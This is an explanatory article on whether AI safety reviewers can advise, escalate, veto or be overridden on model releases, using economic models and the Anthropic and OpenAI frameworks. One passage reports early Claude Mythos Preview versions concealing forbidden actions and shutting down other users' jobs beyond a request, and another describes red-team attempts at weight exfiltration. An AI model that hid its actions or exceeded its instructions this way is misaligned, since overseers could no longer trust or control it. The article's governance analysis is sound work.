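# Veto and escalation authority of safety reviewers in AI development teams

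## What safety reviewers do and what authority they can hold

A safety reviewer at an AI company is a person or group that judges whether a model, or a step in its development, is safe enough to proceed with. Reviewers try to make a model help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, study how it behaves when it works unsupervised for long periods, and write up the results for whoever decides on its use. OpenAI advertised for a head of this work in December 2025. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), the duties included building threat models (accounts of how a model could lead to serious harm), running capability tests, setting risk thresholds and determining when a model needs extra safeguards or limits on its release. A job description like this doesn't specify whether, in a dispute, the reviewer can stop a launch or only recommend that somebody else stop it.

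Most leading developers publish a frontier safety framework, a policy on how they assess and respond to severe risks from their most capable models. Such a policy is easy to follow when there is time to spare, but harder under schedule pressure, the push to finish or shorten a review because of a date, a rival or a commercial commitment. Everyone can see what the company loses by launching late, but the harm that a longer review might prevent is uncertain, and nobody sees it if the review succeeds.

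### The path from training to release

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's path into research, internal deployment and external deployment. Anthropic documents a similar path for its Claude models in its system cards, the long testing reports it publishes with major models.

Testing starts while the model is still in training. Engineers save copies, called snapshots, at various points, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes tests on several of them. Testers also use a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, because when a model refuses a dangerous question, they can't tell whether it could have answered. The company considers both the release candidate and the trend across earlier snapshots when it makes its final judgment of risk.

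Some checks run automatically during training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes detectors that inspect a model's internal activity and pass suspicious cases to more thorough automated investigators. A likely breach of a critical security boundary triggers an alert to the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that structured safety documentation should be a condition for continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and reward.

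Internal use, the next stage, carries its own risks because staff let the model write code and operate tools inside the company's systems. Anthropic used to open a snapshot to its staff once the tests during training looked acceptable. In February 2026 it added a 24-hour gate for Claude Mythos Preview, a model whose capabilities had risen sharply. According to the model's system card, Anthropic kept it out of the company's coding agents and restricted it to a small testing group while specialists in alignment, interpretability and security ran about a dozen sets of checks in parallel. One check replayed a week of real coding requests from staff. In another, security specialists tried to get the model to smuggle out its own weights, the numbers that make up the model. The testers combined their findings into a single recommendation, which research leadership reviewed before lifting the block.

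Testing continues after staff gain access. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a long-running model exposed failures that earlier tests had missed. The company paused access and built new tests based on those failures.

Before a public release, testers examine the final candidate and outside groups run their own tests, and Anthropic considers the results among other inputs when deciding whether to launch. Its subject experts document their findings on severe risks, colleagues comment, and a designated officer makes the final determination. Every three to six months, the company also publishes a risk report covering all its models. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the same officer approve that report, and the board is normally told afterwards. A tester's finding can therefore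 be summarized several times before it reaches anyone with the power to act on it, and a serious flaw may be reduced to one line in a long list.

### Advice, escalation, veto and override

Suppose a company plans to release a model on Friday. On Monday a tester discovers that anyone who splits a forbidden request into innocent-looking pieces can get the model to write working code for breaking into hospital networks. Fixing this will take two weeks.

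A tester with advisory authority has the right to be heard before someone else makes a decision. The head of product can read the tester's memo and launch anyway without the company breaking any rule. OpenAI has an arrangement of this kind. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of leaders makes recommendations that senior management can approve or reject. These recommendations can still be specific. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, they range from approving a deployment to requesting further tests or stronger protections.

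Escalation means taking a safety disagreement to a higher or separate body that can decide it. Here the tester goes past the head of product to a committee of the board. This right is much more useful if the committee meets before the launch. It could still postpone the launch on Thursday, but by the following Tuesday customers would already have the product unless the launch had waited. The right's usefulness also depends on which disputes the channel accepts. Anthropic's policy lets staff report possible breaches of the policy, anonymously if they wish, but a tester and a manager can disagree about how bad a flaw is without either breaching the policy.

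A veto is the power to stop a step, legally or procedurally, by withholding approval. Under advisory authority, the tester had to persuade the head of product to stop a release. With a veto, the release form needs the tester's signature, so the burden of persuasion moves to the head of product. An unfinished test blocks the release just as a refusal does, because the form stays unsigned.

*On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, proposes a rule of this type, under which four separate groups would sign off on any potentially risky deployment. It cites the space shuttle Challenger, lost in 1986, whose engineers could advise against the launch but could not veto it. The commentary argues that requiring the four signatures would have prevented the disaster. This assumes that the signers would have been under less pressure than the people who decided to launch.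 The commentary also concedes that a company that isn't committed to such a system can easily ignore it.

An override is a decision to proceed against a reviewer's recommendation. If the tester only advises, the head of product can override the recommendation by launching. If the tester holds a veto, the company has to find an officer whom the rules allow to set it aside, change the rule, replace the tester, or break its own procedure. Each of these leaves more evidence than ignoring a memo. An override can be reasonable, since testers make mistakes too. For example, a manager might go ahead after checking that the attack code fails against any real hospital network.

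### Formal and real authority

Formal authority is the right to decide, as written in a rule, charter or law. Real authority is effective influence over the decision, whoever holds that right. Economists who model organisations separate the two because the person entitled to decide often knows less than the person giving advice. A launch committee that cannot interpret a safety tester's results, but trusts the tester, will usually follow the tester's recommendation, which gives the tester real authority without any formal right. Conversely, a tester whose signature is compulsory may have little real authority if they sign because the last person who refused lost their job.

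*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) proposes a dedicated team and an overseeing board for the internal use of AI models, but notes that an external board may fail, depending on its ultimate authority and on who can disband or overrule it. It gives the example of OpenAI's former board, which dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Within days, Altman was back and most of the directors behind the dismissal had left the board.

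Someone also needs to check that safety reviewers use their written powers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's framework as giving separate risk teams the authority to intervene in development timelines and launch decisions. It scored that framework zero for both audit and oversight because it found no mention of internal or external auditors or a board risk committee. The framework gives nobody the job of noticing if those teams stop using their authority. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) suggests auditors who report directly to the board and examine the company's controls as well as its models. It finds little evidence that current checks on AI developers are this extensive.

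Reviewers' authority is hard to judge when leadership agrees with them. In the 24-hour review of Claude Mythos Preview, the testers recommended internal use and research leadership allowed it, so the review doesn't show what leadership would have done if the testers had recommended against it. The later decision to keep the model from general release is more informative. Anthropic made that decision largely because of what testing had revealed about the model's hacking ability, and stated that its scaling policy had not required it. Findings can evidently influence a decision even when no formal rule requires it, but without such a rule the company could decide differently next time.

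### How authority shrinks while the rules stay in place

The simplest way to weaken a reviewer is to shorten the test. The tester still signs off, but has four days instead of three weeks to do the work. Anthropic gave testers 24 hours to examine a model before staff could use it, and reports that this encouraged them to concentrate on the most blatant failures. The most concerning behaviours emerged only during later, monitored use by staff. Early versions of the model sometimes hid actions that they appeared to recognise as forbidden. When a researcher asked one version to end a single test job, it shut down similar jobs belonging to every other user. Testing missed such behaviour partly for lack of time, but also because the automated tests handled very long sessions poorly and a small testing group could not reproduce the variety of real use. The 24-hour window was still an improvement,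 because earlier models had gone to staff without having to pass such testing.

Late access does similar damage because a tester who first sees the finished model on Thursday evening has almost no evidence on which to base a veto. In reviewing its own exercise, Anthropic recommended rehearsing the tests on an earlier snapshot to find technical problems before the testing window opens. However, results from an earlier snapshot may not hold for the version that ships.

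A company can also keep a rule but change the threshold that triggers it. Suppose the rule forbids releasing a model that writes working attack code, and a manager redefines "working" to mean usable by someone with no training, so the hospital flaw no longer counts. Such changes can be honest, since people learn over time what a test measures. A threshold can also become unclear without anyone intending it. Claude Mythos Preview reached the top of many of Anthropic's objectively scored tests, so the company relied more on trends and reports from its own staff. A reviewer who relies on impressions is probably easier to talk out of an objection than one who can point to a failed test.

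Reorganisation has a more ambiguous effect on reviewers' authority. Goryachev (2026), in *OpenAI's IPO Push Dissolved Its Catastrophic-Risk Safety Team*, relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI folded its Preparedness team into other groups during a restructuring ahead of its stock market listing. Such a move may scatter reviewers and cut them off from senior management, or it may put them closer to the engineers whose work they check. The second-hand account does not show which happened at OpenAI. Reviewers' authority depends on whether they can still reach someone who can stop a launch, and whether they now answer to a manager whose targets require launching.

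The last route leaves the least evidence. The tester describes the flaw on a call, the head of product promises to look into it, and neither writes anything down. Months later, the file contains no objection and therefore no override, so an investigator cannot tell whether the tester objected or agreed.

### Signs that authority held or gave way

Outsiders rarely see the argument inside a company. They can, however, look for four kinds of trace.

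| Question | Authority held | Authority gave way |
|---|---|---|
| Did the reviewer's finding change the decision? | The company delays, restricts or repairs the model because of the finding | The launch goes ahead with the flaw in place |
| Did the review keep its time? | Testers get the planned days, on the version that will ship | The date stays fixed and the testing shrinks |
| Did anyone record and explain an override? | A named person gives written reasons before the launch | Reasons appear after trouble starts, or never |
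| Did the reviewer suffer for objecting? | The reviewer keeps the job, the access and a place in later decisions | Demotion, exclusion or dismissal follows the objection |

A changed decision is the most telling of these, but it does not by itself show whether reviewers had the authority to block a release. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that in September 2026 OpenAI declined to release a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, that fell short of its bar for safety. Reviewers may have had the power to block the release, or executives may have been free to ignore them and chosen not to. An unchanged decision is also ambiguous, because the head of product may have launched on Friday after an engineer found a quick and effective repair.

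Review time is easier to measure if someone wrote down the original plan. Retaliation is the hardest to establish, because people leave jobs for many reasons. And if a company has punished no reviewers, it may have a healthy culture, or its reviewers may be too afraid of punishment to object.

### Why aviation and nuclear power are the usual comparisons

Writers on AI safety borrow heavily from aviation and nuclear power. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) recommend that AI developers adopt the safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough in a given setting. They note that safety cases are already common in both industries. OpenAI names the same two industries as its standard for training runs.

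Aviation and nuclear power both have safety functions separate from production, and in both, delays are expensive because a grounded aircraft or an idle reactor loses money every day. Most importantly, both have had decades of public inquiries, in which investigators read internal memos, questioned managers and published who had objected and who had gone ahead anyway. By contrast, evidence about AI companies comes largely from the companies' own documents and press reports.

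The comparison is weaker on technical matters. OpenAI concedes that it will be hard to make safety cases for AI as rigorous as those for aircraft or reactors, because each new level of capability brings behaviour nobody planned for. An engineer who objects to a cracked part can often compare it with a written standard, but an AI tester may first have to convince colleagues that the test result is meaningful. The inquiries are therefore a better guide to how organisations treat objections than to how often an AI reviewer's objections will be right.

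## Arguments and models: when a reviewer can stop a release

Economic models help show when the person in charge of a release will follow a safety reviewer's advice, and when a veto would change the outcome. Most of these models describe bosses and employees in general, or traders at banks, so they need some adapting to fit safety reviewers on AI teams.

### Why a superior follows advice

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) describes a superior who has the right to decide and a subordinate who investigates the options. Several possible projects look alike until somebody finds out what each would yield, and at least one would be very bad for the superior. Each side chooses how much effort to spend, and more effort gives a better chance of learning the truth. The subordinate then recommends a project and the superior picks one.

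If the superior has learned the facts, she chooses the option she prefers, whatever the subordinate recommends. If she has learned nothing, she accepts the recommendation, because a blind choice could be much worse. Suppose a reviewer, as the subordinate, has a 70% chance of understanding a model's risks, and a launch executive, as the superior, has a 20% chance. The reviewer's recommendation decides the outcome when the reviewer understands the risks and the executive doesn't, which happens 56% of the time (0.7 × 0.8). If the executive studies harder and her chance rises to 60%, that figure falls to 28%.

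In the model, the superior investigates more when she has more at stake and when the subordinate's aims differ more from hers. She investigates less when she supervises too many people or has little time. In one version, she can start investigating only after a proposal arrives, and each day of investigation costs a day of profit. She stops investigating and approves sooner when the product's commercial life is shorter.

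Urgency therefore helps whoever makes the proposal. A hurried executive will probably sign a release plan drafted by reviewers, but if the product team proposes a launch date, she will probably approve it because she has no time to look into the reviewer's objection.

Aghion and Tirole also find that a subordinate whose aims differ sharply from the superior's may withhold early information, because a better-informed superior is more likely to overrule him. A reviewer who expects to be overruled might likewise withhold a preliminary finding until the evidence is too strong to dismiss, by which time the launch may be days away.

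These results assume that the superior would rather do nothing than act blindly, and that the subordinate's favourite project never leaves her worse off than doing nothing. Both assumptions can fail in release decisions. An executive may see launching as the normal course and a delay as a loss. She then doesn't need the reviewer's advice to act, and she may disregard a warning she can't interpret.

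### Keeping the decision or handing it over

An executive who knows less than her reviewer could also let the reviewer decide. Suppose she has to choose how many weeks to test a model, and the reviewer always wants slightly more testing than she does. A reviewer who only advises has a reason to exaggerate. The executive knows this and discounts the advice, so the reviewer can credibly tell her only something vague, like "a short delay" or "a long one". If she lets the reviewer decide, the model gets a little more testing than she wanted, but the decision uses everything the reviewer knows.

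*Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) compares these two losses. According to the summary in *Leveraging private information when interests diverge* (Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof, 2026), handing over the decision is better when the disagreement is small compared with the superior's uncertainty. The result also requires that the superior know which way the subordinate leans, that the subordinate know all the relevant facts, and that the superior have no private information. An executive who knows about a rival's plans or a customer's contract does not meet the last condition.

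The answer changes when the choice is yes or no, as a release decision often is. *Accept or Reject?* (Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Norman Sørensen, 2014) studies an adviser who leans towards approving projects. If the lean is small and the decision-maker has no evidence of her own, taking advice and handing over the decision give the same result. If the lean is large, she may ignore the adviser. When she has her own evidence, she does better by hearing the advice and deciding herself. The same logic applies to an adviser who leans towards caution, so a reviewer who always recommends delay may have no influence.

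People in experiments share more information than the theory predicts. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof had managers choose among three projects with advice from a better-informed worker. Workers almost always told the truth when both sides wanted the same project, and distorted their advice mainly when interests conflicted. Managers often kept the decision and relied on what workers told them. These results are mildly encouraging for advisory authority, although participants faced no launch dates or career risks.

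### A worked example

In the models so far, the best arrangement is the one that most benefits the superior. They leave out harm to people outside the organisation, even though preventing that harm is the main reason for having safety reviewers.

Suppose that delaying a release costs 20, in any unit of money, and would let engineers find and fix a severe flaw. If the company releases the model with the flaw, the harm is 1,000. The company bears 100 of this through lawsuits, repairs and lost customers, and other people bear the rest.

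| Chance of a flaw | Company's expected loss from release | Total expected harm from release | Cost of delay | Company prefers | Lower total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30 | 300 | 20 | Hold | Hold |
| 10% | 10 | 100 | 20 | Release | Hold |
| 1% | 1 | 10 | 20 | Release | Release |

The company will hold a release only when the chance of a flaw exceeds 20%, but the total harm justifies holding it whenever the chance exceeds 2%. At 30%, good advice is enough to stop the release, because an executive who understands the risk will hold it for the company's own sake. At 10%, she can fully understand the risk and still prefer to launch. A veto is therefore useful between 2% and 20%, if the reviewer counts everyone's losses.

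When the risk is 1%, the company is right to release. But if managers blame the reviewer for accidents and never for needless delays, the reviewer has no reason to approve the model. Blocking it wastes 10, while blocking a model with a 10% risk saves 80. If every model carried one of these two risks, and more than one in nine carried the higher one, a reviewer who blocked everything would do better than a company that released everything. A reviewer who could tell the two kinds of model apart would do better still.

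A veto can also be the wrong choice. If users would lose 90 by waiting for a useful product, the total loss from delay is 110, so releasing is right even at a 10% risk, where the expected harm is 100. Courts could also make a veto unnecessary. If they made the company bear more than 200 of the 1,000 in harm, it would hold the 10% model voluntarily.

Schedule pressure widens the gap between the company's threshold for holding a release and society's. Suppose a rival is about to launch, and the company's cost of delay rises from 20 to 60 because customers would switch. The company now holds the release only if the risk is above 60%. The cost of delay to society barely changes, since most of those customers would get a similar product from the rival.

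### How everyday pressure erodes safety margins

The example treats a release as a single decision, but Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, argues that major accidents usually grow out of many small decisions. He pictures an organisation's daily work as movement inside a space with three boundaries. The organisation goes broke if it crosses the first, the workload becomes unbearable if it crosses the second, and the work is no longer safe if it crosses the third. Managers cut costs to stay away from the first boundary, and staff save effort to stay away from the second. People keep trying small variations in how they work, and under these two pressures the variations drift towards the safety boundary.

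Backup protections make the drift harder to see, because weakening one of several defences against the same accident has no visible effect. A tester might drop a check because monitoring after release should catch the same flaw, while the monitoring team becomes less careful because testers have already looked. Rasmussen finds this pattern in the capsizing of the ferry at Zeebrugge. The people responsible for cargo, passengers, schedules and docking had each economised in their own area, and none could see how their choices combined.

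A veto over release doesn't remove these pressures, which can still shorten the tests the reviewer relies on. Rasmussen doubts that wider safety margins last, because people adapt and use them up. Safety campaigns counter the pressures, but only while the campaigns continue. He prefers to make the boundary visible and let people practise working near it. For an AI company, this would favour explicit test thresholds over a general instruction to be careful.

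Rasmussen's account applies only where there is steady pressure to save money and effort and where signals of approaching danger are weak. It gives no rate of drift, so it can't be used to predict when an organisation will reach the boundary. His main examples, including Bhopal and Chernobyl, are disasters, so they don't show how many organisations under similar pressure stayed safe.

### How rivals make caution costly

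Much of the pressure on an AI company comes from its competitors. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random from a range, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its system succeeds with a probability equal to the team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. Teams also have a level of enmity, from 0, where they don't mind who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster.

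A team that cuts precautions slightly is more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster if it does. When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, these effects balance when each team's safety level equals the range of capability divided by the product of enmity and the number of teams, up to a maximum of 1. If the range and enmity are both 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. If two teams have an enmity of only 0.5, both choose full safety. The risk rises when teams know each other's capabilities. In the first two-team example, the chance of disaster goes from 50% to about 67%, because a leader with a rival close behind has to cut precautions to stay ahead.

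Armstrong and colleagues treat each team as one decision-maker, so their model has no reviewers. Their equations still suggest that, in this setting, a veto does far more good if competitors believe in it. In the two-team case with a 50% chance of disaster, suppose a reviewer in one team insists on full safety. If the rival changes nothing, the chance of disaster falls only to about 44%, because the less careful team now wins seven times in eight. If the rival knows about the veto and adjusts, its best safety level rises to about 0.82, and the chance of disaster drops to about 12%. The cautious team also gains, since its chance of winning safely rises from a quarter to a third.

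All of this assumes that precautions slow development, that coming first is worth a great deal, and that each team chooses its safety level once. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, drop the last assumption and let two firms change speed at any time. In their model, safety research advances at a steady rate, and both firms face a shared risk of disaster whenever the leader gets ahead of that research. The firms race if this risk is low. If it is high, only restraint is stable, and at levels in between either outcome can last.

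Openness helps in their model, though it hurt in the earlier one. Firms that can see each other's progress can respond when a rival speeds up, so hiding a new AI model for a while makes restraint harder to sustain. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is less hopeful. In its analysis, a catastrophe that would strike both winner and loser cancels out of each side's decision about when to move.

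There is little experimental evidence on races. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired 338 participants, who chose in each round between a safe move of 1 step and an unsafe move of 1.5 steps that raised their own risk of a setback. Increasing the maximum risk from 60% to 90% did not significantly change how often people chose the unsafe move, contrary to the researchers' preregistered prediction. In exploratory analysis, participants were more likely to choose the unsafe move after an opponent had done so, and players who were behind took more risks than players who were ahead. These patterns fit the race models, but they need a new test because the researchers looked for them after their main predictions had failed.

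### The case for one accountable executive

On one view, reviewers should advise and a single accountable executive should decide. "Accountable executive" is a term from aviation safety rules for the senior manager who answers for safety and controls its funding. Someone has to weigh a delay against a possible disaster, and a person who answers for both has a reason to take both seriously. That person would release the 1% model that a fearful reviewer would block.

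Shared control has drawbacks. Aghion and Tirole note that when several owners split the profit, each gains less from checking a proposal and may leave the work to the others. Dessein (2007) finds in *Why a Group Needs a Leader* that a leader who decides after open discussion often makes better decisions than a majority vote, partly because members spend less time arguing for their own interests. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) want a named person to be responsible for every consequential decision, so that a committee can't obscure who is accountable (*Who Can Say No?*).

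But naming the responsible executive on the form doesn't change the company's incentives. If there is a 10% chance that the model has a flaw, a well-advised executive who answers to shareholders will still release it. Holding her accountable helps only if the penalty she expects reflects the harm to outsiders, and no penalty could match the harm from a catastrophe.

Responsibility can also become diffuse long before the decision reaches the person who signs off on the release. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that a release may be the last of hundreds of decisions, including which tests to run and which incidents to class as minor. By the time she signs, stopping may look unreasonable. They propose recording these earlier decisions too, along with who challenged them and how the decision-maker answered. They add that such a record is of little use unless it can lead to a correction or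 a penalty.

### The case for a veto

The best argument for a veto is the 10% case, in which the executive understands the advice and has a financial reason to reject it. Unlike a more persuasive report, a veto can solve that problem, as long as the reviewer's pay and career don't depend on the launch.

A veto can also improve proposals before they reach the reviewer. Landier, Sraer and Thesmar (2009), in *Financial Risk Management*, model a trader who picks an investment and a risk manager who must approve it. The trader's bonus makes her favour the riskier asset even when the evidence favours the safer one. Because she expects the manager to refuse a bad choice, she may pick the better asset in the first place. Marino (2007), in *Delegation versus Veto in Organizational Games of Strategic Communication*, finds a similar deterrent effect when the superior holds the veto, provided weak projects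 are common enough. A product team that expects a refusal might fix its model's safeguards earlier.

How well this works depends on the quality of the evidence. In a simple case of the model by Landier and colleagues, the risk manager earns the same from either asset and the costs of approval are evenly spread. If the evidence is right 80% of the time, the trader picks the sound asset unless the risky one would pay her more than 16 times as much. If it is right only 60% of the time, that threshold falls to 2.25 times. Unclear safety test results would weaken an AI safety reviewer's veto in the same way. Landier and colleagues also find that independence fails when the risk manager shares in the profits, or when traders can offer him a better job in return for approval.

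The main objection to letting reviewers stop a release is that they may be too cautious. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare a reviewer judged by outcomes to a surgeon who keeps his death rate down by refusing the sickest patients. They propose judging each decision by what the reviewer knew at the time, so that a reasonable approval doesn't end a career when it turns out badly. Reviewers would also have to answer for delays they couldn't justify.

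Another remedy limits how long one person can stop the work. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) proposes that any member of staff could trigger a first halt over an extreme and imminent risk, with longer pauses requiring increasingly senior approval. If the delay that costs 20 lasts ten days, one day costs 2. Even at a 1% chance of a flaw, a one-day halt is worthwhile if the extra testing has a little more than a one-in-five chance of catching a flaw that exists. The reviewer gets time to investigate, and a more senior person takes responsibility for a long delay. But that person may face the same commercial pressure as the launch executive, so the design guards against over-caution partly by weakening the veto.

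Executives may also pay less attention once a reviewer can stop a release. In Aghion and Tirole's model, giving a subordinate formal authority makes him investigate more and his superior investigate less. A company could end up with a well-informed reviewer whose mistakes nobody above him would notice.

### The case for an outside authority

A company can usually take back any right it gives its reviewers. *Informal Authority in Organizations* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 1999) assumes that formal authority inside a firm always stays with the boss. She can promise to ratify a subordinate's decisions, and her reputation gives her a reason to keep the promise, but she can still break it. She is most tempted to do so when a lot of money depends on one release, which is also when a reviewer most needs her to keep it.

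Competition strengthens the argument, because a developer that pauses while others continue may lose its position without making the world safer. Anthropic raises the same concern in its policy. *Risk Management Failures* (Bouvard and Lee, 2016) describes financial firms that rush to seize trading opportunities before their rivals. Time pressure makes risk management more expensive, so firms drop it, which adds to the pressure on the rest. Each firm's choice is rational, but together they end up worse off. A rule that binds all of them could stop this, whereas a veto inside one firm leaves its rivals free to continue.

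*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests how such a rule might work for AI. Companies would first share their own safety tests with a regulator, and independent bodies would gradually take over more of the testing. The regulator could eventually refuse to authorise a release, or require further tests and stronger safeguards. An executive who wanted to overrule her reviewers would then have to convince a regulator she doesn't employ.

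Regulators have their own weaknesses. Rasmussen reports that US regulators typically needed six to ten years to write adequate detailed rules. An AI rule that took that long could describe systems that nobody uses any more. In shipping, he found that owners influenced the classification societies that certify ships, and that the two groups failed to keep legislators properly informed. Fudenberg and Koh mention critics who fear that government intervention in AI would mainly protect established firms from competition. If politicians blame a regulator for accidents but not for delays, it also has the same reason to block a 1% model as an over-cautious internal reviewer.

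A regulator also needs to know enough to disagree with a company. If it depends on the company's own test results, it is in much the same position as Aghion and Tirole's uninformed superior and will often approve what the company proposes.

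## What AI companies' own rules allow reviewers to decide

Where no regulator can refuse a release, a reviewer's formal authority comes from rules the company wrote for itself. Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a 2026 commentary by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI. Anthropic (2026) says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted theirs within a few months.

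The frameworks are similar mainly in structure, in that the company is supposed to add safeguards when a model reaches a certain level of capability. But reviewers' powers can differ greatly between companies, depending on a few sentences about who approves a release, who appoints the approvers and who can reverse their decisions. Anthropic and OpenAI publish different rules on these points.

### Anthropic: two people approve

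Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on July 8, 2026. The Responsible Scaling Officer is in charge of carrying out the policy and approves risk reports with the chief executive. Before the two see a draft, its authors' colleagues look for weak methods and missing evidence, and Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too. The chief executive and the officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and decide on any development or release plans that depend on it.

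The two people who decide whether to approve the report then promptly send their decision, the report and the internal comments to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that appoints some of the company's directors. The board can therefore read a reviewer's written objection even if those two people rejected it, but only after they have approved the report.

The one exception is that the board and the Trust must both approve the report, giving each a veto, if "marginal risk" plays a major role in Anthropic's decision to go ahead. This is the argument that Anthropic's own models add little danger because other companies' models already pose the same threat. The policy has no test for what counts as a major role. The Responsible Scaling Officer makes judgment calls in interpreting the policy, and so may help decide whether the officer's own decision needs the board's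 approval.

Risk reports don't accompany each release, so between reports the main check is the officer's separate duty to approve "relevant" development and deployment decisions. This is the closest thing to a veto in the policy, although Anthropic doesn't define which decisions are relevant. The next report must also cover whether past decisions to use riskier models internally still seem reasonable. This review may improve later decisions, but it happens too late to prevent the ones under review.

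Anthropic's policy is unclear about what happens if the chief executive wants to release a model and the officer refuses. It could mean that both must approve, so either can block the release, or that they make one joint decision, in which case the chief executive, as the more senior, would probably prevail. Anthropic provides no tie-break and doesn't require them to take a disagreement to the board. The policy also doesn't specify who appoints the officer, how long the appointment lasts or who can end it. If the chief executive can replace the officer, the veto works only when the chief executive is willing to accept it.

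The policy doesn't name the officer either. According to the website AI Productivity, Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, took over the post in 2024 from another co-founder, Sam McCandlish. A co-founder can argue with the chief executive almost as an equal, which few testers could do. But a co-founder presumably owns part of the company, and that kind of stake undermined independence in the model by Landier and colleagues. A chief science officer also helps produce the models that the Responsible Scaling Officer must judge.

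### OpenAI: reviewers recommend and leadership decides

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, last updated in April 2025, separates the reviewers from the decision more sharply. Before a release, staff run automated tests and compile the results in a capabilities report for the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group that makes recommendations. If the model has crossed a danger threshold, the group also needs a safeguards report, which covers how the model could cause severe harm, how well each safeguard works and how much risk remains. OpenAI expects the group to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while reducing the risk.

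The group does make some decisions itself. It approves the threat models, decides whether the framework covers a given model when that is unclear, and can request more intensive testing. These decisions can matter more than the final recommendation. If a model is rated "High" in a risk category, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. At the next level, "Critical", OpenAI also needs them during development, and must halt development until it has specified what adequate safeguards would be. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026 after the company had paused some training, placed a model at the Critical level for the first time.

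"OpenAI Leadership", which the framework defines as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, makes the release decision and decides whether to accept the remaining risk. Leadership also appoints the group's members and its chair, who makes the group's final decisions. Members serve renewable one-year terms, so leadership can remove a member who objects too often by letting the term run out.

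Leadership can also decide without the group. Under the appendix on decision-making, the group cannot "filibuster", or block a decision by delaying its own part in it. If the testers who found the hospital flaw on Monday asked for two more weeks, leadership could still launch on Friday. The rule is useful when leadership needs to restrict a dangerous model before a committee can meet, but OpenAI did not limit it to decisions that make a model safer.

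The board's Safety and Security Committee sits above leadership. OpenAI announced in 2024 that it would become an independent oversight committee, chaired by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. The committee can review decisions and require information from leadership, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. But the framework doesn't require leadership to consult the committee before rejecting the advisory group's recommendation, and it gives the group no right of appeal. To reverse a decision in time for Friday, the directors would have to hear about it by Thursday.

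Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* (2026) describes the committee as having final authority over releases. Under the framework, however, leadership makes final decisions and the board can reverse them. OpenAI's separate commitments to state attorneys general may give the committee more power than the framework does.

### A second OpenAI framework and an unfinished rewrite

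In May 2026 OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. It overlaps with the Preparedness Framework but sets a much lower threshold for harm. The Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The newer document includes single incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. A reviewer could therefore find that a risk meets the newer framework's threshold but not the Preparedness Framework's.

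The newer framework also contains a firmer rule on releases. OpenAI will not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels until further safeguards reduce that risk. For details of who decides, the framework refers readers to the appendix of the Preparedness Framework, which gives leadership the decision to accept or reject the remaining risk. The main addition is that the directors of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversee these risks in Europe. The reviewers' position is unchanged for releases in the United States.

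On August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would revise the Preparedness Framework to bring training and release safeguards together, but no replacement seems to have appeared by late November. The company still applied the existing thresholds when it classified Astra in September. Its November account of risk management covers containment, monitoring and release safeguards, but OpenAI does not present it as a new version of the framework. The April 2025 appendix therefore still appears to determine who can approve a release.

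| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who prepares the evidence | Subject experts, with comments from colleagues | Staff who test models and safeguards |
| Who recommends | No separate body | Safety Advisory Group |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or a designated person |
| When the board must approve | When marginal risk plays a major role (the Trust must approve too) | No such case in the framework |
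| Who can reverse a decision | No procedure in the policy | The board |
| Who appoints the reviewers | Policy does not specify | Leadership |
| What happens if the reviewers haven't finished | The officer's approval is still missing | Leadership can decide without them |
| Who approves changes to the rules | The board, after consulting the Trust | Leadership, on the group's recommendation |

The last row, which covers changes to the rules, affects all the others. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can propose a change to the policy, but the board must adopt it. At OpenAI, changes to the Preparedness Framework go through the same process as releases, so leadership can rewrite the rules that limit it unless the board steps in.

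### Which dangers the rules cover

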